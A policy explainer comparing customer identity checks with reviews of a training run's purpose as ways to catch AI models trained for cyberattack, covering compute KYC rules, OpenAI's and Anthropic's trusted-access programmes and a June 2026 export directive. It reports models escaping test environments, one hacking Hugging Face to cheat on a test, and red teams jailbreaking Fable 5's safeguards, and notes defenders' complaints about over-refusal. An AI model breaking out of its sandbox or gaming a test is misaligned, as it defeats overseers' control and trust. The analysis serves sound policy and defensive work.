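# Screening the purpose of AI training, rather than the customer, to catch models built for cyberattack

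## How AI models become able to hack, and where a check can be placed

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Security teams use the same models to find and repair those weaknesses, so withholding the models from everyone would deprive defenders as well as criminals. Regulators and AI companies therefore have to distinguish between these uses, and they can try to do so in two ways. An identity check is any control that decides access by who the customer is; banks and cloud-computing companies call it "know your customer". In a training review, an examiner looks at what a model is learning to do, based on the training run's objective, data and test results, whoever the developer is. Such a review would start from a training declaration, in which the developer states what the run should achieve, what data it will use and how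 the developer will test the result.

### From a flaw to a break-in

An offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to carry out steps of an intrusion. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes two skills within it, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, for instance by reading the code. An attacker also needs exploit development, which means using a known weakness to make the software do something its owner never authorised.

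A program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name without checking that the name fits, a flaw called a buffer overflow. A model that reads the code may notice the missing check and test it by running a copy of the program and entering a 500-byte name. The extra bytes spill into neighbouring memory and the program crashes, which confirms the flaw. A full exploit takes more care, because the model has to choose the extra bytes so that they overwrite the exact place where the program keeps the address of its next instruction and make it run code the sender chose. Modern operating systems have protections that make this last step much harder than this outline suggests.

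A defender of the program would do nearly all of this too. Suspicious code often turns out to be harmless, and the people who maintain a program have limited time to check it. A working exploit shows them that the flaw is real. Users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, noticed that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, which helps confirm suspected flaws. The defender's work differs from the attacker's only after the flaw is confirmed, when the defender writes a repair and the attacker looks for machines that still run the faulty version.

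The resemblance holds for whole networks as well as single programs. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy institute CEPA, cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger's observation that exploiting a network and defending it begin with the same steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several of them to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It then fixed the ones that turned out to be real, but an intruder would have wanted the same list. Knowledge or tools that serve both protective and harmful ends are usually called dual-use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, considers the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use.

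### How a model acquires the skill

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection that normally includes source code, programming manuals and published descriptions of past security flaws. The model therefore learns a good deal about security even if no one intended it to.

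Post-training is the later, cheaper training that shapes this general model for particular tasks. The developer may supply worked examples for the model to imitate, or may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error in a training environment, which is a simulated task with an automatic score. Hacking suits this method because a computer can verify success. In CyberGym, a test that Epoch AI describes, the model receives a description of one of 1,507 past flaws and has to produce something that crashes the program. The attempt counts only if it does not also crash the repaired version. In another test, ExploitGym, the model proves that it has taken control by retrieving a secret string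 of characters. Both tests are meant to measure what models can do, but a developer could turn tasks of this type into training environments by rewarding a model for passing them. The scoring would be the same whether the developer wanted to protect software or attack it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or retrain it. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers send it requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). This lets the developer refuse a request, watch for abuse or shut an account. A developer cannot do any of this to someone running downloaded weights, and that person can also use post-training to remove the model's refusals or add skills.

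The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model by itself only produces text, so the harness runs the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and keeps it working for hours. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have adopted harnesses originally built for red teaming, which means staging an authorised mock attack to find an organisation's weak points. A better harness can make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself, so a review of the model's training would not detect the added danger.

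### What current models can do

The newest official assessment is *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their systems. It appeared on the same day in December as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes how two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of two official security standards. The NCSC adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and it warns against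 treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

A month earlier, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, had published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). It concludes that AI increases the reach and speed of familiar attacks, and that AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) now carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step, reportedly with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. GAO's experts also pointed out that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, which is a problem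 for any scheme that would make permission depend on a measurement.

British officials trace the danger mostly to old weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, told organisations in November that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a previously unimaginable scale. At that time, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

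### Five routes to an attacker

A dangerous cyber capability can reach an attacker in five ways, and a control that blocks one of them may do nothing about another.

1. A general model becomes good at hacking. The developer wants a better programmer and problem solver, and skill at breaking software comes with it. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, carries the company's own "Critical" rating for cyber capability, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. In the Frontier Model Forum's summary of the companies' scales, OpenAI gives that rating to a model that meets either of two conditions. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

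2. A developer openly trains a model for security work, and somebody then misuses or leaks it. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI names two systems of this type, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a flaw-finding system from China's 360 Digital Security Group. They are examples of the open training, and neither is a case of misuse.

3. Somebody trains a model for attack and hides the purpose. Dual use makes the cover story easy, since a developer can truthfully describe the project as a tool for finding bugs and leave out whose bugs, and why. An attacker whom GAO describes came part of the way in June 2026, by building a laboratory in which AI agents tried out malicious code against different security products. What this attacker improved was the malicious code, and GAO describes no training of a model. Still, a laboratory that reports which attacks slip past a security product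 is not far from a training environment.

4. Somebody privately retrains an open-weight model. The expensive part of the work is already done, and the starting point can be strong. NIST, the US standards institute, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own when an operator directed it to and gave it initial access. An attacker who runs such a model exactly as its developer published it has not retrained anything, and is simply using a general model that has become good at hacking.

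5. Somebody uses an existing model through a false, stolen or resold account. This involves no training. In the attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026, the model behind the harness was either a cheap open one or one that the attackers reached through illegal API resellers. A reseller holds the account with the AI company and passes the access on, so the company may never learn who is typing.

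### Two customers, and the gap between intent and capability

An identity check can apply to a customer who rents specialised chips from a cloud provider to train a model, or to one who uses a finished model through an account with the company that made it. The two customers may be unrelated. A laboratory can train a model on rented chips and never sell access to it, and a thief with a stolen password can use a model without renting any chips. Both checks would miss a company that trains models in its own data centre, because it rents no chips, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home, because they need no account.

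A training review looks at the developer instead, but a model's capabilities can go far beyond what its developer intended. Williamson recounts how an OpenAI model, during a security test, got around the limits on its internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model for its defence, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then succeeded with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

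AI companies have mostly based their own safety rules on what a model can do. The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members typically concern two abilities: giving a person with limited expertise real help with a sophisticated attack, and carrying out a whole attack without human involvement. None of them depends on what the developer intended the model for. Such rules can catch a model that became dangerous by accident, but they cannot distinguish a company that trains a model to repair hospital networks from one that trains an equally skilled model to extort money from hospitals. A rule about intent could in principle do so, if the developer tells the truth or leaves traces of the real aim in its choice of data and tasks.

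A training declaration gives evidence of both intent and capability. The stated objective is evidence of intent, though a dishonest developer can write a harmless one. The planned tests measure capability, and the data and training environments are evidence of both. Would examining these catch dangerous models that identity checks miss, and could it do so without obstructing people who train models to defend computers?

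## Checking who rents the computers

Training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips wired together, which most developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies can therefore check a customer before a large training run begins. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how the United States might organise such a check, drawing on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Three months later, in January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed its own rule. The text is reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

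The banking precedent is a warning about enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers tried much harder to avoid them.

### From sign-up to refusal

Both schemes begin with the provider collecting information, but they cover different customers. Egan and Heim would examine only customers who use a very large amount of computing, roughly what it took to train the leading models of 2023. The Commerce rule would have covered every foreign customer of rented computing, including people on free trials, but no account whose holder and owners were all American. A foreign customer would have had to supply a name, an address, a means of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the internet addresses from which they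 used the account. Egan and Heim would add incorporation papers, a list of directors and a short statement of what the computing is for, which brings a small part of training review into their identity check.

The provider then verifies the customer's details. The Commerce rule would have required it to have a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity before opening the account, and would have allowed it to use documents, other methods or both. Egan and Heim suggest checking the details against domestic and foreign government registries. They expect little difficulty, because a company that can afford this much computing has already given the same papers to its bank.

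A genuine company can still be a front, so both schemes include a check for the beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The Commerce rule would also have made providers responsible for foreign resellers of their computing. Each reseller would have had to run the same identity programme, and a provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct its faults would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

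The provider would have kept its records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Most of this information would have stayed with the provider until investigators asked for it. Each year, the provider would have sent Commerce a certificate describing how the programme worked and how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. Egan and Heim want providers to report more actively, by alerting the government to customers on US sanctions or export-control lists, customers with unexplained funding, and anyone who orders far more computing than the most advanced models normally need.

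The last step is refusal, and a provider would have had to set out in advance when it would reject a customer, restrict their use while it checked, or close their account. The Secretary of Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or for a country where many such people obtained US cloud services. Egan and Heim regard this as the great advantage of controlling rented chips over controlling exported ones, because a provider can switch off a customer's access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

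Commerce was willing to exempt a provider from the identity programme if the provider ran an approved scheme to detect abuse, which would have included watching accounts for suspicious activity.

### The training reports in the Commerce rule

The exemption did not cover the rule's separate section on training. If a provider knew of a deal with a foreign person that could produce a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report it. The listed capabilities included finding vulnerabilities, choosing targets and controlling an attack remotely. The proposed reporting duty therefore already depended on both the customer's nationality and the model's expected abilities.

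In one of the rule's worked examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one, and the initial specifications fall outside the rule. During training, the American company changes its procedure or learns something new about what the model can do, and now has reason to think the rule covers the model. It must then report the run. Commerce had thus accepted that a training run can become worrying after it starts, and that an examiner might have to look at it more than once.

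In the report, the provider would have stated the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, some information on training practices (including the type of chip), and how it protected the trained weights from theft. The form had no field for the objective, data or planned tests, which a training declaration would set out. Commerce could have asked follow-up questions, but only of the provider, which might not have known the answers.

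The proposal appears never to have become law. It rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and partly on an order from Trump's first term about foreign abuse of US cloud services. AGORA still listed it as proposed in a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since.

A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will serve certain customers remotely. These customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies once a data centre, or a set of linked ones, provides such companies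 with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers use for training, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It is therefore an identity check with a size limit. It exempts commercial recommenders, but its trigger does not single out models trained for cyberattack, and a criminal group based outside the listed countries would not meet it at any size.

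### What the provider can see

A cloud company knows a good deal about a customer without opening any files. It bills by the hour, so it knows how many chips of each type the customer used and for how long, and can estimate the total number of operations. It also knows how the chips are connected, because the customer normally specifies this in the order. Developers who train large models want one tightly connected cluster. Egan and Heim think such details can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, although both can use a great deal of computing. They suggest that patterns of network traffic might make the two easier to tell apart.

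Egan and Heim propose using these signals to test the customer's statement of purpose. If a company says it will run a customer-service model and its usage looks like training, the provider should ask questions. This would expose a customer who lied about the type of work, but not one who truthfully declared a training run and lied about what the model was learning. Two developers who train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one to write patches and the other to write exploits, could receive identical bills. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated use is hard to verify.

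Encryption makes closer inspection difficult even for a willing provider. Customers of the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can hold their own encryption keys, so the provider stores data it cannot read. Customers can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while the chip processes it. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes both as standard offerings at these companies and points out that a law requiring closer inspection might force them to build a way around their own products.

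### Could the law require a closer look?

Lu, writing in a Harvard law journal, sees two constitutional obstacles in the United States. One is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not bind a private company that searches its customers' data for its own reasons, but a company that does so on the government's orders may count as the government's agent.

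Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have therefore treated services that search voluntarily as private actors. Lu argues that providers under the Commerce proposal would also have counted as private actors, since it required them to report what they knew but not to scan anything. A law that ordered providers to examine training data would be harder to defend, because the leading companies do not publicly claim to do this now and could not easily say they were doing it for their own business reasons.

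The safe version is also weaker, because a provider will seldom have anything to report beyond the size of the training run if it is allowed to rely on what it already knows and its products keep it from knowing much. Automated screening would not fully solve this. If software flagged a run and no employee looked at it, the government might need a warrant to open the files. Appeals courts have disagreed on that point in the child-abuse cases.

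The law is also unsettled on whether customers have a right to privacy in encrypted training data. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a container, which courts have long treated as evidence that the owner expected privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language, which had never received constitutional protection. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital information, notably by requiring a warrant to search a phone's contents. Customers have a weaker claim to privacy in usage records. The Court held in 1979 that people have no protected privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give these to the telephone company. Lu expects the same reasoning to apply to chip-hours and payment details.

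The second obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually allow a duty to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, so a requirement to report that a named customer used a certain number of chips would probably survive. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could serve an attacker is more vulnerable, because the provider would have to give an opinion about something it cannot see clearly. The Commerce proposal came close to imposing such a duty, because it tied reporting to a model's potential capabilities and left the technical test for later.

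Lu objects most strongly to forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. In 2016 the FBI demanded something similar from Apple for one gunman's iPhone, then got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the matter. Some commentators argue that such software only performs a function and expresses nothing. Lu answers that a cloud company's encryption embodies its public promises about privacy, and that a general way around it would expose a vast amount of innocent data to find a few dangerous projects.

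Lu accepts that staying within these limits makes the scheme less useful, because regulators learn less. But the privacy objections concern a provider that opens someone else's data. If the developer described its own training run, nobody would have to break encryption to read the description. The developer might still object to being required to speak, especially if it had to give opinions about possible misuse. An examiner who wanted to check the description against the actual data would also face the question of access again.

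### How small a dangerous training run can be

Since providers can measure computing and cannot see purpose, most proposals use the amount of computing to decide which runs deserve attention. The revoked 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers estimate the operations in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, only these active parameters count.

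Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion active parameters and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of security material. This would take 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9), or 1.8 × 10^21 operations, which is about 55,000 times below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, because the model also has to generate its attempts at each task, but even a tenfold increase would leave the run more than 5,000 times below the threshold.

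A real case is smaller still. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters for privilege escalation on Linux, which means turning ordinary user access into full control of a machine. They wanted a security tool that organisations could run on their own hardware without sending sensitive data to an outside company. The two stages of training took about 1 hour 40 minutes and 11.5 hours on four H100 chips and cost an estimated $121.08, not counting data collection, tuning and evaluation. The model's success rate on a test of twelve scenarios rose from 40.8% to 93.3%.

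The four chips ran for about 53 chip-hours in total. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training, so the training cannot have taken much more than 1.9 × 10^20 operations, over 500,000 times below the threshold. The skill is narrow, useful only to someone who already has a foothold on the machine, and a model like this is far less capable than the systems that broke into AISI's simulated network. Still, it is an offensive cyber capability, and the training cost less than many people's monthly phone and internet bills.

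Lowering the threshold enough to include the 30-billion-parameter example would also include a great many ordinary businesses adapting models to their own work. The example would cost just under $3,000, at the $2.29 per chip-hour that Normann and colleagues used in their estimate and with the chips running at 40% of full speed. Egan and Heim reject a threshold that covers every model because it would yield too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. They acknowledge that some less advanced models already make malicious cyber activity easier, and they leave these to other measures, such as intelligence work on known attackers.

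Their scheme also relies on the size of an order for a practical reason. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, so somebody at the cloud company already knows about it and has a reason to find out who is paying. They expect most customers to fall far above or far below the threshold. That makes the largest developers easy to identify, but it also means that nobody examines customers who do only cheap post-training.

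A regulator could try counting the operations used to train the original open-weight model as well as those used to retrain it. The total might then exceed the threshold, even for a $3,000 job. But the provider would have to know which model the customer had loaded, and the bill does not show that.

### Who gets past the check

The identity check works best against a foreign developer that needs thousands of connected chips for months and has a reputation or assets to lose. Such a customer is hard to hide, and the provider can cut it off partway through. The developer could try to split the work into smaller jobs, as bank customers split their deposits once banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim want providers to watch for one customer posing as several, and to share information with their competitors where competition law allows. A very large run is also technically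 harder to split, because chips in separate data centres exchange data more slowly.

Shell companies are a more serious weakness. A beneficial-ownership rule helps only if the named owner is the real one, and Egan and Heim expect determined actors to keep disguising themselves. They suggest that government investigators could make spot checks, which is realistic while only a few customers buy computing on this scale, but not for the thousands who could afford the retraining in the illustration.

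Once a provider had confirmed that a developer was American, the Commerce scheme would have required no further checks, whatever the developer was training. It would not have checked developers who owned their hardware either. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of extending their scheme to companies that train on their own chips, but they think this would probably need new legal authority, and they mean technology companies with very large data centres. Four H100s fit in a single server, and neither the export rule of November 2026 nor the abandoned identity scheme would give anyone a reason to ask what the server's owner is training.

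## Checking who uses the finished model

A company that sells access to a finished model can learn more about its customers than a cloud provider can, because it can read their requests as well as check their identities. OpenAI and Anthropic use both checks in trusted access programmes, which give vetted cybersecurity defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

### What identity adds to a filter

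Both companies screen requests from the public. As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its screening relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look dangerous. Some requests are ambiguous because an attacker or a defender might make them, such as asking a model to find the flaws in a piece of code. Anthropic blocks these requests on its public model. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, a user who slightly misleads the classifier still gets nothing dangerous, but more legitimate work is blocked.

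A better classifier cannot fully solve this problem, because a defender and an attacker may type the same words. Knowing who typed them helps. In an invented example, 5,000 people ask for a working exploit, and 100 of them are criminals. An identity check turns away 95 of the criminals and, by mistake, 490 of the 4,900 honest applicants. Of the 4,415 people who remain, only five, or about one in 880, mean harm, so the company can reasonably answer nearly everything they ask. However, 490 defenders have lost access, and the five remaining criminals, probably the best disguised, now have a model that seldom refuses.

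OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The company wants to use objective criteria, such as identity verification, to decide who gets access, and considers it neither practical nor appropriate to choose centrally who may defend themselves.

A restricted release also gives the owners of important software time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts this argument for large companies, though the head start is temporary. If the NCSC is right that open-weight models will catch up during 2027, the head start may last only months.

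### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government-issued document. Persona, an outside company, processed the photos (Willison 2026). In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted users. It had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their human-readable source code.

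OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates what users can get at each level of access, including access to the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI first asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a test server to try it on. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live web address. GPT-5.5 refused this even for a verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and used it successfully on the test server.

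OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company also trained its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find unknown flaws and link exploits together. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains in skill were mixed, as GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

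The customer check is the same whether a model has merely learned to refuse less or has learned new ways to attack. It begins only after the developer has decided what to train. GPT-5.6-Cyber belongs to the second of the five routes, in which a developer openly trains a model for security work. Trusted access reduces the chance that the wrong customer gets such a model, but it puts no outside check on the training itself.

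The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. By late November, according to OpenAI, individuals could apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. Organisations can apply for either tier, and OpenAI may ask about their security skills and the work they plan to do. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

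Blue makes several general models refuse less, but in August it raised Sol's score on the test of advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. It does not change the restrictions on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Daybreak Red loosens those restrictions, and it also gives access to the specialised models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features of Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical".

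GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, requires separate approval even within Red. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) connects this to the summer's incidents, in which models broke out of their test environments. Vetting the customer would not have helped in those incidents, because the people running the tests were allowed to run them.

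Approved users still face restrictions. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI monitors use, and approval does not by default include "zero data retention", under which the company stores no copy of a customer's requests.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic began with a much smaller group of users. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June. On 9 June the company released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners to use in defensive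 work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model publicly.

Everyone else in security could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level of access. In October Anthropic divided it into three tiers and began moving Glasswing members to the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

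| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

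An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It must also formally state that it protects its accounts. For Red Team Access, these protections include background checks on staff and limits on what the organisation's computers can connect to.

Red Team applicants must also show a record of real security work. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or to recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least one year of registration, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own attack team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Such a record would be harder for a criminal to fake than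 a name and address, but an honest firm that opened last month would not have one. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Some activities remain forbidden at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data, and people review the warnings its automated systems raise. Organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme without leaving these records.

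Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme with the rules that require banks to identify each customer, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky accounts more closely. An AI company has an advantage over a bank, because a request to a model reveals far more about its purpose than a money transfer does. But it reveals the customer's purpose, and if the customer is using the answers to train another model, the requests may look like ordinary questions.

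### Complaints from defenders

Defenders complained first about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many met high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face also met refusals while it was under attack. The companies offer the programmes as a solution, but these help only defenders who join before they need them.

O'Shei complains that large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work needed to join, but the volunteers who maintain the open-source software in those companies' products cannot. When attackers obtain similar tools, these volunteers will face attacks without having had the head start.

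Both companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic accepts open-source maintainers and independent researchers for Defense Access, even on its cheaper paid plans. OpenAI accepts individuals for Blue, and its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Neither company normally lets an individual apply for the tier that covers the most advanced exploit work. An independent researcher who needs to prove that a serious flaw is real may therefore still be refused help, especially on OpenAI's newest models, where Blue doesn't loosen the restrictions.

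A defender can also buy help from an approved company. OpenAI lets selected partners build its models into security products and services, and names Accenture among them. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude on a client's behalf, provided that the client receives only finished work, never the model's raw output. This condition matters because the AI company can't see the customers that each intermediary serves.

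Users' experience of delay varies. Willison objected in April that OpenAI's quick identity check did not give access to its best security tools, which required another application form. By contrast, the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's filter blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work and a named employer helped, so the case may not be a good guide to how long a beginner would wait. Anthropic now warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

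Defenders outside the United States face another uncertainty. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons the company may turn an organisation away. These include the organisation's legal environment, such as the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Both are reasonable concerns about diversion, but an honest applicant can do little about either.

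### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government sent it an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

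The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that automated work stopped partway through and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a technique that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Britain's AISI had also been testing the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the leader of AISI's red team as saying on 9 June that the team had bypassed the safeguards for single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes bypass them for tasks of several steps. SiliconANGLE could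 not establish whether AISI's work influenced the order.

Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique revealed no unusual capability. When it gave weaker models the same problems, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, including competitors' products, so others could repeat the comparison. It also complained that the government had acted without a transparent process, and later proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks.

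Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of American users regain access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Newsday reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to government-approved, US-based organisations.

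With a working nationality check, Anthropic could have obeyed the order while keeping the models running for Americans. The check would also have excluded foreign companies and officials who applied under their real names, which would help somewhat if the aim is to deny a rival state easy access.

It would have done little about the jailbreak, which works equally well for an American, and it would not have stopped a foreign spy with an American's stolen account. The order as written also shut out AISI's British testers, who were looking for the weaknesses that worried the government, and Glasswing partners abroad who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

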